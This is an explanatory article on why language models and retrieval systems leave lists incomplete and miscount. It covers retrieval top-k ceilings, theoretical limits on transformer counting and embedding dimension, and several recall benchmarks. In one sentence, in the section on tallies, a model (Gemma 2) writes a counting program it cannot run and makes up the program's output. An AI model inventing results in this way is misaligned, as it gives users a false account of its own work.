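# Why language models and retrieval systems miscount and leave lists incomplete

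## What counting and "list all" questions demand

An exhaustive question asks how many things fit a description, or asks for all of them. Examples are "How many of our supplier contracts renew automatically?" and "List every court opinion that cites this case." Answering reliably requires finding every item that qualifies. People now ask these questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and of search systems that use those models to read documents. These systems often leave items out, and a count based on an incomplete list is correct only by chance.

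A system can answer most questions correctly even if it misses some relevant documents. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) by Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, a test of agents that compile lists from the web, gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A vast number of documents contain the answer, so a system can overlook nearly all of them and still get it right. The paper contrasts this with "Identify all clinical trials for mRNA vaccines initiated in 2024." Some trial may appear in only one registry entry, and a system that overlooks that entry gets the answer wrong. The list is also harder to check. One reliable page confirms the capital, but someone checking the list of trials has to confirm each entry and then establish that no others belong there, which the list itself can't show.

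A lot often depends on the answers to such questions. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) describes a physician who reviews the medical literature for drugs associated with an adverse reaction, and a paralegal who needs all the court opinions that refer to a given set of cases. Some questions that ask for only one name also require complete data. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of gaps in databases, gives the example of asking which astronomer discovered the most planets. A database that lacks the record-holder will return the runner-up.

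Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, put the task formally. A question q names a type of entity T and some conditions φ₁, …, φₘ. If E(C) stands for all the entities that a collection of documents C mentions, the answer set is

Ans(q, C) = { e ∈ E(C) : type(e) = T, and φᵢ(e) is true for every i }

The answer set contains everything in the collection that is of type T and meets all the conditions. For the example question "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?", T is "dataset", the only condition is being used for multi-hop question answering, and the count is the size of the set. A condition holds only if the collection explicitly supports it, so a famous dataset that none of the documents mentions is left out.

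Collections are long, so systems process them in pieces. Zhu and colleagues express the full answer as the union of the answers from all the pieces, with duplicates merged. Merging matters as much as reading, because a dataset may appear under its full name in one paper and an abbreviation in another but must count once. When a question has two conditions, one document may show that an item meets the first and another that it meets the second. A system that judges each piece by itself will wrongly reject the item both times.

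None of this works unless the description has clear edges. Razniewski and colleagues ask whether islets and rocks count as islands, and whether everyone with a doctorate is a scientist. Until the person asking has settled such points, there is no right number to find. (Counting the letters in a word, which language models are known to get wrong, is a different problem: it comes from the way models read text, in word fragments called tokens, and involves no search for items.)

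### How the systems arrive at an answer

The simplest arrangement is a language model with no documents. Developers train the model to predict the next token of a text, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to hold many facts. The model uses these parameters to produce its answer token by token, but it can fail to recall a fact they hold. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) first gave models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had them supply the fact, then asked about it in other wordings and from the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had 95–98% of the facts by the first test, but without intermediate reasoning they could not reliably give 25–33% of them in answer to questions. Each of those questions had only one answer. To list items from memory, a model has to recall every one, and its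 parameters contain no table it could check to see whether the list is complete.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents. The preparation happens before anyone asks anything: as *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes it, the system cuts the documents into passages called chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. When a question comes in, the system embeds it the same way and fetches the k chunks whose embeddings lie closest, a step known as top-k retrieval. A common measure of closeness, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses, is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings q and e:

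sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The system then usually pastes the chunks into the prompt, next to the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

Embeddings are useful because they can match text by meaning when keyword matching fails. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives the example query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no keywords with the query but has a similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores well on shared keywords but has a similarity of only 28%.

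Exhaustive questions are hard for retrieval systems because each search returns only a fixed number of results, k. OpenAI's service cuts files into chunks of 800 tokens by default and returns 10 chunks per search, or 50 if the developer asks for the maximum. Suppose 80 contracts renew automatically and each is in its own file. One search can return chunks from at most 50 of them, so at least 30 never reach the model, however good the ranking is. In practice the search will cover fewer than 50, because consecutive chunks overlap by 400 tokens. Almost every passage is therefore in two chunks, and one contract can take up two of the 50 places.

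A document collection is often too long for a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this window to a working memory, separate from the text the model learned from in training. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1.33 tokens per English word, which makes *War and Peace* about 753,000 tokens long. The whole novel fits in the window of Claude Fable 5.2, which holds one million tokens according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The ten document collections in *MExAS* range from 0.6 million tokens to 52.3 million, about seventy times the length of *War and Peace*, and eight of them exceed one million.

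A search agent can get around both limits. It is a language model that runs in a loop, picking an action such as a search or a short program, getting the result back, and then picking the next action. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary RAG by who controls the order of the steps. The designer sets the order of a fixed pipeline in advance, while an agent's model chooses each step as it goes, including whether to search again and when to stop. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a folder of documents and let them search the files and write and run code on them. Such an agent could, in principle, work through every document a few at a time.

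Whether the agent does so depends on its stopping rule, the criterion for deciding that the search is finished. Coverage, the share of the collection that the agent has examined, can differ from the share of the answers that it has found. If all the qualifying contracts contain the phrase "automatic renewal", a keyword search can find every one while the agent reads a twentieth of the collection. An agent that reads everything can still misjudge what it reads.

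### Closed collections and the open web

In a closed collection the documents are fixed, so a careful reader can confirm that an item is absent by reading every document. The formal definition above assumes this setting, and Zhu and colleagues forbid systems to use outside knowledge. Nobody can read every page on the open web, so an agent that finds no further items has to work out, as Gupta and colleagues put it, whether it has not found them yet or they do not exist.

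Database researchers treat a statement missing from a database in one of two ways. Under the closed-world assumption, the statement is false. Under the open-world assumption, its truth is unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with a small database entry on Marie Curie that records Polish citizenship and nothing about Australia. If asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system would answer "no" and an open-world system would answer "unknown". The same entry leaves out Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the closed-world system would wrongly answer that Curie didn't win it. The open-world system avoids this error, but it can never answer "no".

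For some questions between these extremes, there is firm evidence that an answer is complete even though nobody has read everything. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of tests for search agents, accepts two kinds of evidence when it audits its own answer sets: a document that gives the full list or states how many items there are, or a check of every member of a fixed group of candidates. One question in *DeepSearchQA* asks for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, by World Bank data for 2023. Although it is a web question, an agent can answer it by going through the World Bank's list of countries row by row. Another *DeepSearchQA* example asks for semiconductor companies with a low share price relative to earnings and a presence in Southeast Asia. The agent would first have to find out which companies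 to check.

When neither kind of support is available, *CMASS* accepts a recorded search that finds no more qualifying items and leaves no plausible candidate unresolved, but states that this does not prove the documents have been exhausted. So a closed collection can still behave like the web if it is too large for anyone to read through.

"List all" questions therefore vary a great deal in difficulty, and readers can't tell from the wording how hard one is. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean test of list-making by web agents, labels each question by whether the complete answer usually sits on one page or has to come from several sources. If one page has the whole list, the agent only has to find that page, which is much like looking up a capital.

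### Scoring a list

Suppose the answer set G is known and a system returns a set S. Gupta and colleagues use the standard measures:

- Recall is the share of the answer set that the system found: |S ∩ G| / |G|.
- Precision is the share of the returned items that belong in the answer set: |S ∩ G| / |S|.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). It stays low if either of them is low.

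They also report exact-set accuracy, the share of questions for which S equals G, with nothing missing and nothing extra. For counting questions, Zhu and colleagues measure the count error, which is the absolute difference between the reported number and the true one. They also divide this error by the true number, because being off by five matters much more when there are ten items than when there are a thousand.

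Now take a question with 20 true items and four systems that answer it differently.

| What the system returns | Recall | Precision | F1 | Exact set | Count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 right, 5 wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | no | 0 |
| 15 right, 0 wrong | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | no | 5 |
| 20 right, 5 wrong | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | no | 5 |
| 20 right, 0 wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 0 |

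The system in the top row reports the correct count, 20, but its list contains only 15 of the true items and five false ones. Anyone who sees only the number cannot tell this system from the perfect one in the bottom row. A system that finds the same 15 items and adds nothing false has a strictly better list but a larger count error. Razniewski and colleagues make a related complaint that the number returned for a question such as how many US universities have physics departments gives little clue to whether it is correct. A test that scores only counts will sometimes reward adding false items, so it needs to check the list as well.

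F1 also obscures a practical difference between the two middle rows, which score almost the same. A paralegal who receives 25 cases can read them and strike out the five that don't belong. One who receives 15 correct cases, with no sign of the other five, has to search again.

### How small misses add up

A recall of 98% sounds close to perfect. Suppose a system finds each of 50 items with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of them is

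0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a system has a 98% chance of finding each of 50 items, independently of the others, it misses one item on average, and almost two lists in three are incomplete. If it makes no other mistakes, its count is wrong just as often. At the same 98%, a list of 10 items is complete about 82% of the time and a list of 200 less than 2% of the time. To produce a complete list of 50 nine times out of ten, the system would have to find each item with a probability of about 99.8%, missing only about one in 475.

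In practice, misses probably cluster rather than occur independently. For example, a system will tend to miss documents together if they use an unusual term for the same thing or rank below the 50th search result. At the same average recall, clustering leaves fewer lists with gaps but makes those gaps larger. In the extreme case, where the system finds either all 50 items or none, the same average recall of 98% means that 98% of lists are complete. A test therefore has to measure exact-set accuracy separately, because average recall alone doesn't show how often a list is complete.

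## Mathematical limits on counting and on retrieval

Better training can remove some of the errors that systems make on exhaustive questions, but others follow from how the systems are designed. A language model can lose a count because of the way it combines tokens. A search can fail to return the right set of documents because of the way embeddings represent them, or because it returns too few. Researchers have proved limits of this kind, but each proof rests on assumptions that many working systems do not meet.

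### Why attention loses totals

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, and then repeatedly mixes these vectors. The mixing step, attention, takes a weighted average of the vectors, with weights that the network assigns and that add up to 1. An average reflects the proportion of each token in the text but not the number of times it appears. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a text written twice in a row. Every count doubles but the average stays the same, so a transformer with no information about token positions gives the same output for the original and the doubled text. Position information solves this problem because a network that also receives the text's length can multiply the proportion by the length to get the count.

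The paper's main task is a very simple form of counting. The network receives a sequence of n tokens and has to output how many times the last token occurs in it. The difficulty depends on the vocabulary size m (how many different tokens exist) and the embedding dimension d (how many numbers each embedding contains).

A transformer with a single layer can count perfectly if its number of dimensions, d, is at least the number of token types, m. Each token type gets its own dimension, and its vector has a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Attention gives every token equal weight, so the average of the vectors contains each type's share of the text. Multiplying by the length turns the shares into counts, and a small network after the attention step picks out the count for the last token.

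With fewer dimensions than token types, the types have to share dimensions. For example, four types in two dimensions could be A at (1, 0), B at (−1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (0, −1). The texts "AB" and "CD" then both average to (0, 0). Adding an A to the end of each, to ask how many As there are, gives "ABA" and "CDA". Both average to (⅓, 0), but the right answers are two and one. No later calculation can tell the two texts apart, because it starts from the same numbers. With four dimensions, one for each type, the averages would be (⅔, ⅓, 0, 0) and (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓), and the counts would be easy to recover.

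Yehudai and colleagues prove that such interference is unavoidable for this method. Once m is at least 2d, at least one pair of unit-length embeddings must have an inner product of magnitude at least 1/√(2d − 1). Suppose d is 1,000 and a text has 1,000 tokens, half of one type in such a pair and half of the other. Interference from the other type then makes the count of either type off by at least 500/√1999, or about 11. In general, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length.

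The preceding analysis assumes uniform averaging, where every token has equal weight. A transformer can also concentrate its attention on the tokens that match the last one. In "ABA", each A then gets about half the weight, while in "CDA" the only A gets nearly all of it. If a token occurs c times, each copy gets a weight of about 1/c, and the network can recover c by inverting that number. This method needs far fewer dimensions, on the order of the logarithm of m, but the inversion is difficult. The weights for 500 and 501 copies differ by only about 0.000004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that does the inverting must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a network of fixed size can count this way only up to some length.

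### How much the counting theorem rules out

A more general theorem covers transformers of any depth, provided that their weights are bounded. It uses two texts. One consists of N copies of a token followed by the same token again, and the other of N copies of a different token followed by the first one. The correct answers differ by N. If many token types crowd into few dimensions, some two types must have nearly the same embedding, and a network with bounded weights cannot turn a tiny difference in its input into a huge difference in its output. On at least one such text, the error is at least

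N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads in each layer, R is the maximum length of an embedding, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the network's parts can amplify a difference. As m grows with d fixed, the subtracted term shrinks and the error approaches N/2.

At realistic sizes, though, the bound is very weak. With 100,000 token types and 4,096 dimensions, 1/(m^(1/d) − 1) is about 355. Even if all the other factors were 1, the formula would not guarantee any error until N passed about 710, and in a deep network the factor raised to the power L is usually enormous. The theorem describes what happens as vocabularies outgrow embeddings, not whether a particular commercial model will miscount a list of 50 suppliers.

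Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit on finding how often the most frequent token occurs, and this limit does not depend on the size of the weights. Even checking whether any token occurs twice requires comparing the whole first half of the text with the whole second half. In a one-layer transformer, all that information has to pass through attention, which carries only about d × h × p bits, where h is the number of heads and p is the precision of each number in bits. That product must therefore grow with the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. Merging duplicates in a list requires the same kind of comparison. But the proof does not work for two or more layers, and real language models have dozens.

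The training experiments give better evidence of what networks learn in practice. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, on texts of 50, 100 or 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512 types. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size. Once the vocabulary was well above the number of dimensions, the networks did no better than guessing n/m, the average count. Networks with more dimensions, or with more layers and heads, fell to this level at larger vocabularies, but all of them eventually did. Networks trained on 50-token texts with 32 types also failed on longer texts, even when the vocabulary stayed the same.

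The paper also tests four off-the-shelf models with two to four billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5). Each had to state immediately how often a number occurred in a list of up to 30 numbers. Errors rose with list length for all four, steeply for Llama and Gemma and much less for the other two, whose training had included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems. These results support the theorem only weakly, because the lists contained at most eight different numbers and the models' embeddings have thousands of dimensions, more than enough to keep eight numbers apart. Something other than a shortage of dimensions must explain much of the failure. The models are also very small by 2026 standards, and Yehudai and colleagues leave open how the largest ones behave.

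### Tallies and programs

A model that writes out its reasoning can go through a list item by item, writing the running total after each one, instead of counting in a single pass. Each step then needs only the last total and the next item, so the model doesn't have to recover the count from an average over the whole text. Earlier theoretical work, which Yehudai and colleagues cite, shows that writing intermediate steps substantially extends what a transformer can compute.

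Writing out the steps introduces its own errors. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason in writing, its accuracy still fell as the lists got longer. In one case the model inserted an extra 2 while copying the list and counted seven instead of six. In another it wrote a counting program that it couldn't run and made up the output. Small slips add up, just as small misses do. If each step is independently right 99.9% of the time, a tally of 1,000 items will be free of slips only 37% of the time.

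An executed program counts without error, so Yehudai and colleagues recommend handing counting to code, which many current agents can do. But the program needs something definite to count. It can count the rows of a table or the occurrences of a phrase exactly, but it cannot determine whether an unusually worded clause makes a contract renew automatically. If a model makes that judgment and passes the program only 75 of the 80 contracts that renew automatically, the program will report 75. With code available, the counting theorem matters little for exhaustive questions, and the main difficulty becomes finding the items.

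### Which sets of documents a query can return

Embedding search finds items by comparing a query's vector with each document's vector. This also has limits, which the four points from the counting example can show. Suppose four documents are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A query at (x, y) gives them scores of x, −x, y and −y. It can return the first two documents as its top two only if x and −x are both greater than both y and −y. That is impossible, because at least one of x and −x is zero or less, and at least one of y and −y is zero or more. Queries can return only four of the six possible pairs. Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help, because a query always returns neighbours. Adding a third dimension does help, because the documents can then be placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, where every pair is returned by some query.

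Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, generalize this to n documents in d dimensions. They require that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores each document in the set higher than each document outside it, by a gap of at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. Then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is about packing. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so one can draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any two overlapping. All the balls must fit inside a slightly larger ball of radius 1 + γ, and in d dimensions there is room for only so many.

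With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the formula gives at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. The size of the set matters far more than the size of the collection, which is a problem for exhaustive questions because their answer sets can be long. The assumption is very strong, though, because nobody will ever ask for most of the possible sets. *QUEST*, a test collection that Weller and colleagues discuss, has 325,000 documents and therefore about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20, but only 3,357 queries.

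### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test whether real embedding models struggle with many combinations of documents. It has 50,000 short documents, each a profile that lists fewer than 50 things a person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and exactly two profiles answer each one. All the answers come from 46 of the profiles, because 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give every query its own pair.

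Weller and colleagues compared three types of retriever. Single-vector models turn each document into one embedding. Multi-vector models keep an embedding for every token, match each query token to the most similar document token, and add up the similarities. BM25, a method from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows recall in percent.

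| Retriever | Type | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | single-vector | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | single-vector | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | single-vector | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | multi-vector | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | keywords | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

Promptriever was the best of the single-vector models, but it left four in five relevant documents out of its top 100 results, even though each query had only two. Keyword search with BM25 nearly solved the task, but the task suits it because the profiles use the same words as the queries. In a version with only the 46 relevant profiles, Weller and colleagues replaced the words for things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding, and BM25 then scored below most of the single-vector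 models.

### Are there too few dimensions?

Weller and colleagues attributed the failures on LIMIT largely to the limited dimension of the embeddings. Several 2026 replies dispute this. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that if no minimum gap is required between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any collection in which each query has at most k relevant documents. For LIMIT, k = 2, so five dimensions would be enough, and the models in the table have thousands.

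The construction numbers the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). The five numbers in a query's vector are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree four, and the score of document j is the polynomial's value at j. Such a polynomial can cross zero four times, so it can be positive at documents 17 and 30,112, say, and negative at all the others.

Such embeddings would be unusable in practice, because the last number for document 50,000 is 6.25 × 10¹⁸ and the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be almost equal. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) derive a guaranteed minimum distance between the scores and zero for vectors of length 1. For LIMIT's size, that minimum is less than 10⁻²⁰, a distance that ordinary rounding would wipe out. Weller and colleagues make the same objection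 in their appendix, because the construction needs infinite precision in general.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that if every set of k documents must be retrievable from a large collection, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions are used. Weller and colleagues' gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible once k exceeds about 25. Their figure of 425 dimensions for sets of 100 is wrong, because no number of dimensions is enough. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a gap near the maximum requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection, and that this many is also enough. The number required nearly doubles when the answer set doubles in size and hardly changes when the collection doubles.

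For pairs of documents, as in LIMIT, this requirement is small, so something else must cause the models to fail. The 46-profile version has the same queries and relevant profiles as the full dataset, yet Qwen3 Embedding found 74% of the answers in its top 20 on the small version and only 5% in its top 100 on the full one. Most of the failure therefore came from adding irrelevant profiles, an effect S and colleagues call drowning. If one irrelevant document in a thousand outscores a relevant one, about 50 will do so in a collection of 50,000 and fill the first 50 places. S and colleagues saw a milder form in ordinary text, where recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20% after they added a large batch of web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts.

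### Whether training helps

If embeddings have enough capacity, better training might help models use it. The evidence on LIMIT conflicts. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other things people like, and its top-ten recall on the real test reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues trained on some of LIMIT's own queries and tested on the rest, and top-ten recall rose from about 1% to 40%. They conclude that the models fail because long lists of unrelated likes are unfamiliar to them.

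That split allows a shortcut, however, because the same 46 profiles are the correct answers to both the training and the test queries. A model that learned only which 46 profiles these are, and ranked them first in random order, would score 22% in the top ten and 100% in the top 50. S and colleagues' model did score 100% in the top 50. The shortcut can't explain everything, because after training on another variant of the dataset the model scored 39% in the top ten and only 74% in the top 50, which requires some ability to rank. The training also reduced the model's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web-search questions, from 63% to 38%. A multi-vector model learned LIMIT almost perfectly and lost about one point on MS MARCO.

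Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, more cleanly separate two possible causes of failure, the document embeddings and the query vectors. They froze the document embeddings and, for each query, computed a vector that would rank the known right answers as high as possible. This method needs the answers in advance, but it shows what the document embeddings allow. Recall with these vectors was above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets. With the vectors that trained models produced for the same queries, recall rarely reached 50% and often stayed below 25%. In most cases, a good query vector existed but the trained model did not produce it. After training on LIMIT queries, a larger Qwen3 model placed only 6.8% of the answers to new queries in its top two, compared with 4.3% for picking two of the 46 profiles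 at random.

The one clear exception to the high ceilings was a collection of COVID-19 research papers in which the median query had 529 relevant documents. Wikum and colleagues' method gives only a lower bound on what is possible, so the shortfall doesn't prove a geometric limit. But it appeared in the dataset that most resembles an exhaustive search, and the theory also gives reason to expect difficulty with long answer sets.

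Requests with several conditions, such as "red or blue, and wool or fleece, and with a hood or a high collar", add to the difficulty. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of such requests for which single-vector embeddings need a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of multi-vector embeddings grows only polynomially. A multi-vector model can keep one vector for each condition, check whether any part of the document matches it, and add up the results. An earlier proof, in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026), concerned approximating multi-vector scores with single vectors. Agarwal and colleagues show that the hard example in that proof becomes easy if the embeddings only have to rank relevant documents first.

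Agarwal and colleagues' example is consistent with the 2k + 1 result. Since 2k + 1 dimensions always suffice, a task can need exponentially many dimensions only if some of its answer sets are exponentially large, so the proof is about very long lists. They also built a shopping test from such requests, with 50,000 products. Multi-vector models did two to ten times as well as single-vector models before training on the task, and about twice as well afterward.

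### The ceiling on a single search

The limit in the earlier example of the 80 contracts requires no geometry. If an answer depends on R different passages and a search fetches k, then

recall ≤ min(k, R) / R

A search that returns 10 passages can find at most about 8% of 120 relevant ones. For the median query in the COVID-19 collection, a search that returns 100 documents can find at most 19% of the relevant ones. LIMIT needs only two documents per query, so this ceiling does not contribute to its poor scores. A system that uses a single embedding search to answer questions that require long, complete lists faces both this ceiling and the problem that causes the poor scores on LIMIT.

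The ceiling assumes that each missing item needs a passage of its own. If one passage contains a table of all 120 items, a search with k = 1 can succeed. The ceiling also applies only to a single search. A system that fetches 10 passages at a time could collect all 120 items in 12 searches if no two searches returned the same passage. In practice, searches with similar wording return many of the same passages, so the system would need more than 12.

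Raising k raises the ceiling but doesn't ensure that the search reaches it. The developer would have to know R to set k high enough, and R is often what the user is asking for. If all 10 retrieved passages are relevant, there are probably more that the search left out. A developer can instead fetch every passage above some similarity score. This removes the ceiling, but it works only if relevant and irrelevant passages have clearly different scores, and drowning occurs because their scores overlap.

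The surest way around both the ceiling and the embeddings is to read everything. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model of 2025, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and the model answered every query correctly. The best single-vector model had placed only 54% of those answers in its top two. But the full collection of 50,000 profiles, at about 100 tokens each, comes to about five million tokens, five times what Claude Fable 5.2 can process at once. A system would have to read the profiles in batches, and models' accuracy tends to fall as prompts grow longer.

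## Tests of what models can list from memory

A chatbot without documents or a search tool can answer only from what its parameters hold. Researchers test this recall with closed-book questions, which provide no sources, and compare the model's answers with a checked list. The best models still often omit items, even when the full list has only two.

### The knowledge-base debate

Around 2020, researchers debated whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Alan Turing, born in, London). Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, argued that it could not, partly because of lists. Anyone can print the contents of a database, but a model has no such contents because it only assigns probabilities to possible answers. Their example was the Turing Award, a computer science prize that had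 73 winners at the time, all of them in the public knowledge base Wikidata. When they gave GPT-3 the words "the Turing Award was won by", its predictions included two winners, John Hopcroft and Andrew Yao, but also Stuart Shieber, who had not won. To find all 73, a user would have had to read far down the ranked predictions, through a mixture of right and wrong names, with no rule for where to stop.

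Researchers have since recorded much of what a single model will state. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) began by asking GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked about the things named in the answers, and continued this way for ten layers. The process took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples, about three quarters of them true. The successor, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), has 38.4 million triples, which anyone can filter and count with ordinary database queries.

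These collections answer only part of the 2021 objection. They contain what the prompts drew out of the model, and researchers can only estimate statistically how much more it knows. They also omit facts that their own entries imply. Every spouse entry should have a matching entry in the other direction, but *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found that only 16% of those in GPTKB v1.5 did. For siblings the figure was 23%. When the auditors asked the model for missing reverse entries, it usually made up a name and gave the right one 9% of the time.

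### Two accounts of one fact

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a closed-book test called ElephantBench from disagreements between web pages. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27, so the answer set contains both dates. Each answer set consists of the values, usually two, that sources report for one fact, rather than a list of items in the usual sense.

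The researchers started with web documents that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data, because these documents contain facts that few other pages repeat. A language model labelled each document by topic. It then compared documents that shared a topic or mentioned the same person, place or event, and marked each pair as agreeing on a fact, contradicting each other or being unrelated. A second model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of the contradictions. Half of the questions name their subject, and the rest describe it through clues, such as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity.

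A model then confirmed that the original documents supported every answer, a web-searching agent looked for independent, authoritative sources for each answer, and human reviewers read the evidence. Removing duplicates left 1,094 questions from 402 separate disagreements.

The instructions tell the model to state all the values it recalls if it remembers that reputable sources differ. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then grades each response:

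- Complete recall means that the response contains every verified value and no wrong one.
- Partial recall means that it contains at least one verified value, but not all of them, and no wrong one.
- Failed recall means that it contains no verified value, or that it contains a wrong one.

The table shows results for some of the 32 models, in percent of questions. The numbers after "Qwen3.5" are sizes in billions of parameters.

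| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The top three models gave every correct answer only about half the time, but a test that accepted any one correct answer would have scored them at about 97%. If every question had two accounts and the model recalled them independently, Kimi-K3's results would fit recall rates of about 95% for the better-known account and about 55% for the other.

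The evidence on exposure also suggests that one account crowds out the other. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in their corpus supported each account. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account was associated with 15 percentage points more complete recall. The same increase for the more common account was associated with 14 points more partial recall and slightly less complete recall. These are only correlations, and the corpus is a stand-in for training data that most developers keep secret.

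Larger models did better, but much of the improvement came from listing some of the answers where smaller models listed none. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, failed recall fell by 73 points, while partial recall rose by 42 and complete recall by 31. Reasoning before answering raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by less than five for the larger Qwen3.5 models, and it slightly worsened the results of the two smallest. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-2B answered that Frederick Douglass was born in 1818 and that some sources suggest 1817, but with reasoning it gave only 1818.

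Many readers would be satisfied with that answer about Douglass, which is a weakness of the test as a measure of missing items. The answer set can include false accounts. One question is how many New Zealand members of parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, and it has two answers, 78 and 80, because the tally was corrected. A model that gives only the accurate figure gets partial credit. Models did much better where both values were worth knowing. Of the 32 models, 30 gave both common estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 million and 100 million, but none gave both reported prices, $4 and $7, of a cheap phone called the Freedom 251.

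### Longer lists

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents 9,045 questions with list answers, which human annotators wrote from Wikipedia tables. The answers average just under five items. One example is a request for the stadiums and arenas with more than 15,000 seats that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, along with the city, capacity and home teams of each. Claude Opus 4.6 named three real ones but missed BMO Stadium and Snapdragon Stadium.

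Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons, reached 60.7%, but that gap also reflects other differences between the models. When the same model answered with and without reasoning, reasoning added 3 to 9 points. Questions that asked only for names were easier than those that also asked for details, where one wrong detail can make the whole item count as wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on the first type and 24.9% on the second.

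The failures look different from those on ElephantBench. On 39% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero because it listed no item that earned credit. Some of these zeros may reflect the strict format, because the grader ignores correct facts outside the numbered list. However, the test is generous in specifying that every answer has between three and ten items, which people who ask for a list rarely know.

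F1 was only one to three points lower on lists of four or more items than on lists of three. Longer lists may still have been complete much less often, because they give a model more chances to miss an item.

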